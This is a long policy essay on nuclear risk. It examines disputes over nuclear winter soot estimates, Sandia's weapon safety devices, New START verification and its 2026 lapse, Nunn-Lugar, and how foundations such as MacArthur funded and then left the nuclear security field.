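| Targets chosen because they burn well | 2 | The direction is probably right, but nobody has established the size |
| Every city burns like Hiroshima | 2 | Nagasaki's fire covered a quarter of the area; averaging the two gives 1.6 |
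| Modern cities burn less easily | 1–2 | Unclear: construction is safer, but cities contain more material |
| Burned area grows in proportion to explosive power | 2–3 | 1.5–1.9 for the warheads in the paper |
| 80 percent of soot reaches the stratosphere | 4–13 | Probably too high, by an unknown amount |
| All six multiplied | 48–468 | |

The warhead count is open to dispute. A reader of *Nuclear winter scepticism*, an EA Forum copy of bean's article, pointed out that the United States and Russia had only about 3,000 deployed warheads but about 11,000 in total, and might use some of the rest later in a war.

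Bean made a mistake about explosive power. The 2008 paper assumed that a bomb ten times as powerful would burn ten times the area. Bean rightly objected that the area grows more slowly, but calculated the correction for 400-kiloton warheads, while the paper used 100-kiloton ones. Bean's own scaling rules give a correction factor of 1.5 to 1.9 for the smaller warheads. If 400 kilotons is the typical size, as bean says, the paper underestimated the fires, because warheads of that size would burn 1.3 to 2.1 times as much as it assumed. Changing only this row to allow for 400-kiloton warheads lowers bean's total to between 12 and 117.

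Bean's evidence on lofting also needs correcting. To show that little soot reaches the stratosphere, bean used the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which burned about 400 million tonnes of wood. From a 1990 paper by Turco and Toon, bean estimated that this wood produced 1.3 to 4 million tonnes of soot, of which about 2 percent reached the stratosphere. But field measurements in temperate forests average only 0.55 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, which implies about 220,000 tonnes for the bushfires. Based on satellite and model estimates, 5 to 10 percent of that soot reached the stratosphere.

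The National Academies put the share at 28 percent, plus or minus 27, but that estimate covers all the smoke from these fires, and most of the smoke isn't soot. An intense city fire might loft a larger share, because not all of these fires produced the tall storm clouds that carry smoke upward. Still, neither calculation gives much support to the 80 percent figure.

The strongest evidence for bean's conclusion is the soot rate that Toon's group used in 2019, which bean's list omits. That rate, 20 grams of soot per kilogram, is 2.6 times the rate for burning buildings and about 40 times the rate for forests. If the 2008 paper used a similar rate, replacing it with the rate for buildings would bring the low end of the total back up to about 30. The rate for buildings might not suit every target, though. Burning oil from the Deepwater Horizon spill produced 39 to 53 grams per kilogram, so a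 burning refinery could produce far more soot than a burning suburb.

A factor of 50 is therefore possible, but it isn't conservative, because Bean multiplied six corrections that all reduce the soot, just as the Pentagon had combined six worst cases in 1963 to justify more missiles. The exact factor matters because dividing 180 million tonnes by 50 leaves less soot than Robock and Toon expect from a war between India and Pakistan, while dividing it by 12 leaves three times as much as they expect from that war.

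### What peer review could catch

When forum members pointed out that the famine study had passed peer review at a leading journal, bean replied in *EA on nuclear war and expertise* that a typical reviewer wouldn't know enough to question the soot estimates. Bean was guessing about the reviewers, but the explanation is plausible, because someone who models wheat can check how it responds to cold without knowing how much of a city burns. Climate researchers had had access to the firestorm conditions for decades, yet the National Academies committee found no study that used them.

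But peer-reviewed science did address the problem. The Los Alamos team published its challenge in a leading atmospheric science journal four years before bean's article, and Robock's group answered it there. Reviewers of one paper may have been unable to catch the problem, but specialists in another part of the chain could still publish a correction. An outsider who reads only the newest famine estimate would miss that dispute, so it helps to find out where a study gets its inputs and look for criticism of those.

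The same test applies to bean, whose knowledge of weapons and targets is most useful at the start of the chain. Bean admitted to having little expertise in agriculture and wrote that the article was not a conclusive debunking. The mistake about the bushfires came later in the chain, in the step on soot, where bean was also an outsider.

### Campaigners and weapons laboratories

Bean also attacked the researchers personally. When asked about the famine study, bean said that Robock and Toon had been "poisoning this particular well for decades" and seemed driven by ideology. Another forum member objected that this wasn't a criticism of the paper. Bean then linked to the detailed criticism, which readers can check without deciding whether Robock is honest.

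Robock campaigns against nuclear weapons. When he announced *Earth in Flames*, his book with Toon, Robock (2025) hoped that the book and the National Academies' study would remind the world of the dangers of keeping nuclear arsenals. But advocacy doesn't show that a model is wrong. One team in the forecasting tournament noted that most nuclear winter researchers seemed to have campaigned for arms control, but that it was hard to tell whether the research or the campaigning came first. The research could have led to the campaigning, since someone whose calculations show that a nuclear war would starve billions has good reason to campaign.

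The critics have interests too. Ross, a historian and himself a critic of the weapons laboratories, argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that nuclear winter would undermine. If attacking Russia would also ruin American harvests, a first strike makes much less sense, even if Russia never fires back. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, also paid for the National Academies' study.

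A better test of researchers' honesty is whether they publish results that hurt their case. Robock looked for a drop in temperature after the firebombing of Japanese cities in 1945 and reported that he couldn't detect one. He and Toon also helped write a study that found smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires left the stratosphere 40 percent sooner than their model predicted. Naval Gazing uses both results against them, but researchers who cared only about the cause could have left the results unpublished. The Los Alamos team likewise chose an assumption about soot that made their conclusion harder to reach.

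### What effective altruists wrote and paid for

A forum member defended the movement's record, saying that effective altruists had been humble about nuclear winter and had mostly funded research into how serious it would be. The claim about humility is largely true. Luisa Rodriguez discussed the scientific dispute at length for Rethink Priorities and thought that Robock and Toon had overestimated the soot. But she showed less doubt in her estimates than in her discussion. She still expected famine after a war between the United States and Russia to kill 5.5 billion people, with a 90 percent chance that the number was between 2.7 and 7.5 billion, a range that leaves very little room for the possibility that the Los Alamos team was right.

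Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, recommended about $3 million for Robock and Toon's research in 2017 and another $3 million in 2020. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, granted about $3.6 million for research on nuclear war, including $1 million for the same two scientists. The two were due to receive about $7 million of the $9.5 million. Bean was appalled to learn of Open Philanthropy's support.

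Funding the university scientists made sense because, according to Ross, the weapons laboratories have far greater resources. Without outside money, the government's weapons designers might have been almost the only people studying nuclear winter. But paying one side of a dispute to improve its models is an inefficient way to settle it. The National Academies recommend having several teams run their models on the same inputs, which shows where their results differ. A donor could have offered to pay Rutgers and Los Alamos to simulate the same city with the same fuel, though Los Alamos might have refused, since Ross says the laboratories don't collaborate with the university researchers.

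### The United Nations panel

The next major assessment will come from the United Nations, whose General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up an independent scientific panel. The UN's *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* says that the panel has 21 members and that the last UN study of this kind appeared in 1988. At an event in April 2026, the panel's chair, Ana María Cetto, said it would publish its study the following year, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026).

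The panel includes people from both sides of the argument. One is Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos (New India Abroad, *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*). Its co-deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. After the first meeting, he said he hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (The Nation, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, 2025).

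Tomonaga announced that conclusion before the panel did its work, and critics will certainly mention this if the report is alarming. They would do better to start with its figures for fuel and for the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere, because any estimate of famine will depend on both.

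## Which methods and institutions lowered the nuclear danger

Nobody can count the nuclear wars that a policy prevented. It is easier to find out whether the policy blocked one way a detonation or war could start, and whether something else would have blocked it anyway. The evidence is strongest for weapon safety, because engineers can test how parts of a bomb behave in a fire.

### What fire does to a bomb

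With many early American nuclear weapons, the crew kept the nuclear material in a separate container and put it into the bomb during the flight. A crash before they inserted it could not cause a nuclear explosion. But as Plummer and Greenwood explain in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (1998), this procedure was too slow for a military that feared a surprise attack. Designers began sealing the nuclear material inside the weapon, so an accident could now involve a complete bomb.

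On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two four-megaton bombs fell to the ground. One went through most of its normal arming sequence on the way down. Only a switch in the "safe" position prevented an explosion, according to reports from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the safety systems of American nuclear weapons (National Security Archive, 2022). A Sandia engineer later said that switches of this type had moved by accident about thirty other times.

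Sandia's engineers had assumed that a short circuit would disable a weapon, and that solder would melt in a fire and break the connection. They used these assumptions in elaborate calculations of the chance of an accidental detonation. Plummer and Greenwood, who worked at Sandia, call some of the assumptions "grossly misleading". From 1968 a team under the engineer Stan Spray burned, baked and crushed components to find out how they behaved. Circuit boards are normally insulators, but charred ones could conduct electricity. Solder sometimes melted, then flowed back and reconnected the wires.

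This work had become urgent after B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule air base in Greenland in January 1968. Both times the bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered radioactive material. The air force stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, according to Wolfgang's *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012).

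That March, Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any single accident. Until then, the usual promise had been "one in a million", with no indication of whether that was per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. Bill Stevens, the head of Sandia's new safety department, pointed out that if the figure was per weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 weapons had about a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental explosion.

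### Strong links and weak links

Sandia's solution begins with a barrier that keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the detonators. The space inside the barrier is called the exclusion region. A perfect barrier would also make the weapon useless, so the barrier includes a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that normally stays open. The strong link closes only after it receives a particular pattern, often 24 signals long, which a fire, a lightning strike or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Most strong links lock after a single wrong signal.

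Any barrier will fail in a hot enough fire. The weapon therefore also contains a weak link, a component it cannot explode without, which fails at a lower temperature than the barrier. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. In burning jet fuel, the capacitor should melt while the strong link still holds, so the weapon can no longer explode by the time the barrier gives way.

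Most weapons have two strong links of different types, one after the other. Wolfgang explains that to prove a single device fails less than once in a million times, engineers would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than they would ever build. If two devices each fail once in a thousand times, multiplying their failure rates gives the same figure, but this is valid only if nothing makes both fail at once. Plummer and Greenwood admit that a shortage of space has sometimes prevented full independence. In the first generation of the design, a hot spot could also damage a strong link before the capacitor failed.

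### Sixteen years of persuasion

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and decided that a disaster was likely if nothing changed. The next year, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler described the problem in writing and named seven types of air-delivered weapon that the government should retire or refit. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions", according to the National Security Archive's summary of a history that Stevens later wrote. Sandia's staff then showed officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts. They had briefed about 5,000 people by 1990, but some senior officials took the briefing as an attack on how they managed the arsenal.

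Sandia's managers once tactlessly described a safety device to air force officers as a "goofproofer", and the officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

Peurifoy had more success with new weapons, because they needed his signature to enter the arsenal. He refused to sign for any that lacked the new devices, and the first bombs to have them entered service in 1976. When Strategic Air Command finally agreed to put coded locks on its bombs, its bombers needed new control boxes. Peurifoy quietly arranged for the boxes to include the generator for the strong links' signal.

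The older weapons took much longer. In 1978 the Department of Energy sent the Pentagon a plan to refit them, based on Sandia's work. According to Stevens's *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), the Pentagon accepted two of the proposed refits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and wanted to exclude another 17. It preferred to replace old weapons, and would consider refits only if they didn't interfere with producing new ones.

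The SRAM, a short-range nuclear missile that bombers carried while on alert, was the last weapon on Fowler's list to cause a fight. In 1989 Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia. Peurifoy briefed him for half an hour, and Glenn took the matter to the secretary of energy. Congress held hearings and the *Washington Post* published the story. In 1990, 16 years after Fowler wrote his letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

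Effective altruists have studied this history as an example of what insiders can do. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Case study* (2022) reposts the summary of an EA Forum analysis, which credits "a small group of focused, committed individuals" with reducing catastrophic risk. Stevens's history supports this claim for new weapons, but less clearly for older ones. Only three refits went ahead, and Sandia met its goals for older weapons mostly because the military retired them early or changed where it deployed them. By the time of the SRAM ban, the Cold War was ending and the air force was arguing that it would soon retire the missile anyway.

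The accident record can't show how much the new devices helped. The United States lists 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. All but one had happened by 1968, eight years before the first bombs with the full set of devices, so the devices can't explain why accidents became rare. The end of airborne alert is a better explanation. Strong links lower the chance that an accident leads to a nuclear explosion, but 32 accidents are too few to measure that effect. Even if each accident had carried a 1 in 100 chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a 72 percent chance that none of the 32 caused one. The burned circuit boards are much better evidence, because they show that safeguards people relied on could fail.

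The work also took longer than the victory of 1990 suggests. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood, who were engineers at Sandia, wrote that the oldest weapons still lacked strong links that needed a unique signal. Sandia Lab News (2013) reported that a factory had just built its 1,000th strong link for the W76-1, a refurbished submarine warhead. Some critics doubted that more safety work was worth the money. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, argued that the weapons due to stay in the arsenal were already protected against accidental nuclear explosions, and that the pursuit of safety "guarantees large appropriations without clear results". Plummer and Greenwood's account of the oldest weapons suggests that Mello was too confident, although Sandia has an interest in finding more to fix.

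### What New START let each side see

Sandia could test its devices on its own premises, but arms control depends on what a rival does out of sight. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *After New START* (2026) argues that the treaty's verification measures mattered as much as these limits. Each measure supplied a different kind of information.

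| Measure | What it told the other side |
|---|---|
| Data exchange every six months | How many missiles, launchers and bombers there were, of which types, and where |
| Notifications | When a missile or bomber moved, entered service or left it |
| Up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Whether the declared numbers were true at a particular base |
| Consultative commission | How the other side explained anything that looked wrong |

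At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built. Up to ten inspections a year could be of this kind.

A few random inspections can deter a lot of cheating. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, checking ten missiles at random would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation, and checking twenty would have had an 88 percent chance. Satellites are a poor substitute because they can photograph a silo but can't count the warheads inside a closed missile.

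New START reduced arsenals less than its reputation suggests. When it took effect in February 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, which was already under the limit, and the United States declared 1,800. The treaty required a modest American cut and no Russian one. It may have stopped both countries from adding warheads later, but tight budgets might have done that anyway. Its clearest benefit was that each government knew what forces the other had, so it didn't need to plan for the worst.

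### How long the gains lasted

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so inspectors worked for only about nine of the treaty's fifteen years in force. Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but Russia suspended its participation two years later, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that some people were calling the treaty a "zombie" by the end.

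Both governments said they would keep to the limits without inspections, and Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) found no evidence of large breaches. But the official compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". *After New START* therefore overstates the case when it says that American officials reported Russia to be below the limits until the treaty expired. The United States had a better way to settle doubts about Russian compliance when inspectors could visit the bases.

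New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification. Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but in January he told the *New York Times* that "if it expires, it expires", according to a fact sheet by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), from just after the treaty expired, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

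The United States objected that a treaty with only one rival no longer made sense. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, made this argument in Geneva the day after the treaty expired, RFE/RL reported. He had a point, because China's arsenal is growing. But China has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), so China has little reason to accept limits now. Insisting that China join can therefore prevent the United States and Russia from agreeing on any limits.

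Six months after the treaty expired, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian daily Kommersant, reported that the United States and Russia were not talking about arms control at all. Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026) reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. Gatilov was blaming the United States for the treaty's end, so his account calls for some caution. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

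On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date and did not commit to reducing arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same declaration 41 years earlier (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

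The treaty's limits ended when the treaty did. The knowledge each side had gained from inspections went out of date more gradually, as missiles moved and new ones entered service. Physical destruction has the longest-lasting effect. A country can put a stored warhead back on a missile fairly quickly, but replacing a scrapped submarine takes years and a great deal of money.

### Paying to destroy Soviet weapons

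The United States paid for a lot of such destruction after the Soviet Union collapsed. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 left it unclear who would control some 30,000 nuclear weapons. Long-range missiles and bombers were based in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which were about to become separate countries. The officers guarding the weapons could not count on being paid.

A Harvard group led by the physicist Ashton Carter, with money from the Carnegie Corporation, was already studying what could go wrong. Its report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, came out that November. Congress had just rejected a proposal by Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin to spend $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. The aid looked like charity for an old enemy during an American recession. Carter then briefed Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Within days they had support for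 a narrower plan to spend $400 million securing and destroying weapons, and the Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8.

The coup created the political opening, but it doesn't explain why the second plan succeeded so soon after the first one failed. The research helped by describing the money as protection for Americans and listing things to buy. The Nunn-Lugar programme then paid for cutting up missiles and submarines, secure railway carriages and containers, fences and alarms at storage sites, and civilian work for weapons scientists.

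According to its official totals, the programme had deactivated more than 7,600 warheads and destroyed more than 900 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines by the early 2010s. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan.

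These totals overstate what the money achieved. "Deactivated" means a warhead came off its missile or bomber, and Russia dismantled warheads itself, without American observers. The START treaty of 1991 already required Moscow to eliminate many of the missiles and bombers, and a bankrupt government could not have maintained all of them for long. Ukraine's decision also depended on reactor fuel and on promises to respect its borders, which Russia broke in 2014. American money probably made the cuts faster and safer, but many of them would have happened without it.

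The case is stronger for guarding bomb material. No treaty required Russia to improve its security, and uranium stays dangerous when a government runs out of money. Here too, though, nobody can say how many thefts the improvements prevented. Unlike scrapping submarines, guarding material takes money every year for alarms and staff. Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining security work at the end of 2014.

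### Talking to the enemy

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one long message from Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. At the end of the crisis, Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles, partly because that was faster than diplomatic channels. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. They chose a teleprinter because written messages give leaders time to think and leave less room for mistranslation.

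The hotline's first serious use was in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, American carriers in the Mediterranean sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow what the aircraft were for, before Soviet commanders could take them as a sign that America was entering the war. This is good evidence that the line can prevent one kind of dangerous misunderstanding, though Soviet leaders might well have waited for an explanation anyway. A direct line is also very cheap, but leaders can lie over it, and a missile attack may leave them only minutes to talk.

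The Pugwash conferences were an unofficial channel between Cold War opponents. Twenty-two scientists from both sides first met in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the conferences have continued since. Soviet participants could report to their own government, so an argument made at a meeting could reach people whom American diplomats found hard to persuade.

Missile defence is the best-known example of how meetings between scientists may have contributed to arms control. At Pugwash and similar meetings in the 1960s, American scientists argued that defences would push the other side to build more missiles. Many of their Soviet colleagues found this strange at first, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument when Robert McNamara made it in 1967. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The scientists probably helped to explain the idea,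 but Soviet leaders also had a clear reason to accept limits on both sides, because their own defences worked poorly and the United States was about to build better ones.

Scientists achieved a more concrete result in the summer of 1986, when the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov and an American environmental group arranged for American seismologists to put instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet government had resisted foreign monitoring on its territory for decades, but Gorbachev already wanted a test ban and was looking for a way to monitor one. As with Nunn-Lugar, the people with the plan were ready for an opportunity they had not created.

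Thomson and Ingram (2023), in *Is traction on nuclear risk possible?*, encouraged effective altruists to support similar work that is still going on, such as that of the European Leadership Network, which Thomson directed. They said the network could document that it had played a leading role among nongovernmental groups in the joint statement of 3 January 2022, in which five nuclear powers said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

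A group may be able to prove that it helped get a sentence into a declaration, but the sentence may not change what anyone does. Thomson and Ingram acknowledged that their other work was slow. After three years of meeting every two weeks, senior Russian, American and European experts were still struggling to agree on how to classify the problems.

### Buying the laboratories' consent

The American weapons laboratories had the most to lose from a ban on nuclear tests. They used tests to check that designs worked, train new designers and justify their budgets. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore urged President Carter not to pursue a complete ban, and Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later said they had changed Carter's mind.

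In August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. In return, the government would pay for a large "stockpile stewardship" programme to maintain the weapons without tests, giving the laboratories new experimental facilities and some of the world's best computers. Their directors accepted the ban on condition that the funding continued. Sandia National Laboratories' *75th History Highlights* (2024) describes the results at Sandia, which improved its testing and computing facilities in 1995. The next year, a machine it had built with Intel passed a trillion calculations a second, and it remained the world's fastest computer into 2000.

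The bargain helped Clinton sign the test ban treaty in 1996, but it did not get the treaty ratified. The Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, after hearing guarded testimony from the laboratory directors. Congress had halted testing in 1992, so the laboratories had already lost much of what they wanted to protect when they negotiated. The money gave them a reason not to fight for the return of testing, and a programme that can replace tests makes it easier for any president to go without them.

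Winning consent this way cost more than $4 billion a year, and critics complained that it kept the laboratories able to design new weapons. The ban also held back safety improvements. Plummer and Greenwood report that, without tests, Los Alamos and Livermore declined to certify new weapons with major changes to their nuclear parts, and that engineers dropped a promising idea for a safer explosive.

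Peurifoy asked officers to admit that their weapons were unsafe and to spend money they wanted for new bombs on old ones. They gained nothing by agreeing, and most didn't. Clinton asked the laboratories to give up something they valued more, but he offered their scientists interesting work and secure budgets in return.

### Good management or good luck

These cases show that people can make particular accidents and misunderstandings less likely, but not whether that is the main reason the world has avoided nuclear war. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories that divide specialists on this question, high reliability and normal accidents, against the American military's records.

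The optimistic theory came largely from researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. They credited the good safety records of such organisations to training, backups, leaders who put safety first, junior people who could stop an operation that looked wrong, and a habit of learning from mistakes.

Sagan found many failures that this theory would not predict. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm went off, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no practice alerts, so they believed a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

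Sagan also argued that backups can create new dangers. The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 had been circling there to watch the base's early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had broken. But this precaution put four hydrogen bombs near the radar. If one had exploded over the base, American commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as they expected to at the start of a Soviet attack.

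The most important part of Sagan's argument is that organisations often hide failures, even from their own leaders, because people who report a mistake risk blame and their superiors risk losing money or control. The Sandia history fits this well. Peurifoy found in the 1970s that the armed services had stopped telling him about accidents. In 1989, Department of Energy officials wanted to mention the SRAM's problems in a routine report to the president, but Pentagon objections delayed the report for more than three months.

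But the same history also supports the optimists. The air force ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, and Walske's new safety limits followed in less than eight weeks. Sandia set up a group outside the design departments to look for faults, and Plummer and Greenwood describe an independent safety review of every new weapon. In 2007 the air force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one base to another and left them unguarded for hours. It was a shocking failure, but it became public and senior officers lost their jobs over it.

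The two theories disagree less once we account for how often an organisation sees its mistakes. Aircraft carriers land planes every day, so their crews soon discover a bad procedure. The worst nuclear weapons accidents are rare and secret, so a bad procedure can go unnoticed for much longer. Spray's team at Sandia burned components on purpose so that it could study failures without waiting for a crash. There is no equivalent test of how a president would decide whether to believe a warning of attack, and although war games come closest, the players know that nobody will die.

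Near misses can help if people use them to learn how a system fails instead of counting them. At Goldsboro, one safeguard held but the others failed together. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, and independently, all four fail only once in 10,000 times. The safeguards at Goldsboro were not independent. The bomb fell from an aircraft and its parachute opened, as in a real attack, so a single accident carried out several of the arming steps. The protection was therefore close to that of the last switch alone. Strong links address this fault because falling from an aircraft doesn't produce the pattern of signals they require.

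A near miss can also help people win an argument. In September 1980, six years after Fowler had warned about SRAMs, a B-52 on alert with SRAMs on board caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons, which was luck rather than the result of any policy. Peurifoy kept a photograph of the fire and used it nine years later when he briefed Senator Glenn at Sandia.

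## Funding a small field and bringing specialists in

Bob Peurifoy could spend 16 years on one problem because he worked at a government laboratory. Most people who work on nuclear risk outside government depend on a few foundations, so a line of work can end when one board changes its mind. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports that private donors were giving about $47 million a year, about $15 million of it from the MacArthur Foundation.

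Longview Philanthropy cites an even higher estimate of MacArthur's share, 54 percent of the $51.9 million in nuclear grants tracked in 2018. Foundations often award several years of money at once, which may explain why MacArthur's share appears to vary so much from year to year. Toma called MacArthur a "keystone" because it supported both the largest organisations and several that had few other big donors. She also described donors who keep a favourite group on "philanthropic life-support", giving it enough to survive but too little to achieve much.

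Many of these donors care more about other problems. The Hewlett Foundation funded nuclear work only from 2008 to 2014. Security had never been central to its main programmes, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). MacArthur's exit was much larger and is publicly documented in detail.

### What MacArthur measured

According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, MacArthur concentrated its giving in 2015 on a few "big bets", each with a time limit and a midpoint review. The nuclear bet aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium usable in bombs, and to eliminate the stockpiles. By June 2020 MacArthur had made 228 grants under this bet, worth $100.8 million in total, to 88 organisations.

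MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact to find out whether the plan was working. For the *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) drew on interviews, surveys, grant reports and an analysis of what members of Congress said. They called a gain "palliative" if it slowed a decline, "stabilizing" if it kept things from getting worse and "transformative" if it made things better.

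| MacArthur's goal | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|
| Short term: officials hear credible proposals, and rival countries keep talking | Good progress, but mostly palliative |
| By 2025: a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms | No clear path; the system was much weaker in 2020 than in 2015 |
| By 2030: a negotiated agreement on bomb material | No clear path; talks on a treaty to stop production had stalled |

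The evaluators found four cases in which grantees contributed to a country's decisions about bomb material. For example, the United States closed a plutonium plant in South Carolina and agreed to pay for research on running submarines without bomb-grade uranium. Grantees did best when officials were already considering a decision. The evaluators could not show how these national successes would lead to a global agreement.

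The MacArthur Foundation announced in early 2021 that it would stop making nuclear grants in 2023. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that they "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time allowed. That judgement follows from the evaluation, but the evaluation doesn't show that the grants were a waste. Several treaties collapsed while MacArthur was paying people to defend them, and nobody knows how many more would have collapsed without the money. MacArthur warns that treating the findings as a verdict on the nuclear field or its grantees would be "a misuse of this report".

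The evaluators were generalists with an expert adviser, and they thanked grantees for being "patient with the limits of our nuclear knowledge". They asked how the work was supposed to change anything, a question Jeffrey Lewis says his field seldom asks itself. Their answer was useful, but the goal they had to test depended on the leaders of the United States and Russia, whom no grantee could control, so the plan could fail even if every grantee did excellent work.

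A dominant donor can also change what a field studies while still funding it. When MacArthur revised its strategy in 2017, it ended its grants for work on security between India and Pakistan. Specialists in the 2024 survey still saw a real chance of serious fighting between the two countries.

### What the grantees said

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was about to lose $335,000 a year from a budget of around $1.2 million. Tierney (2021) told its supporters in *‘A big blow’* that the decision was "misguided and short-sighted". A different group, the Arms Control Association, received $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur. It asked in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* why the foundation didn't choose a more realistic nuclear goal when it found it couldn't reach this one. That is a good question, especially since the evaluators had listed several opportunities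 for further work.

Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, objected to the idea of a deadline. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argued that large problems need constant management and rarely go away, and that success in this field consists largely of things that don't happen. On this view, donors should expect to buy the palliative gains that disappointed MacArthur.

But Krepon also counted every year without a nuclear disaster as a success for the donors. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, about 99 years in 100 will pass without one even if the grants achieve nothing. A better test is whether a grantee blocked a particular route to war, as the planners of the Nunn-Lugar programme did when they found money to secure Soviet weapons. Krepon also cites this case, which is much stronger evidence than the absence of a war.

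MacArthur did at least leave slowly. It spent about $30 million on final grants for new people in the field, research questioning deterrence theory, work on the risks of expanding nuclear power, and a few core organisations. The foundation's *$21 Million to Support a Stronger, More Diverse Nuclear Field* lists Joan Rohlfing's Nuclear Threat Initiative, Lewis's institute at Middlebury and the Carnegie Endowment among the core organisations. Three of the best-known sources of specialist advice for effective altruists therefore had the same donor. The warning gave grantees time to prepare. Chang and colleagues report that one grantee used its award to attract matching money from another donor, and that another planned an endowment to fund a fellowship permanently.

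### Who pays now

Todd (2024) reports in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* that total private funding fell from about $50 million a year to $30 million. Toma's figures give nearly the same result, since subtracting MacArthur's $15 million from $47 million leaves $32 million. Todd notes that the film *Oppenheimer* cost more than three times as much as the field received in a year.

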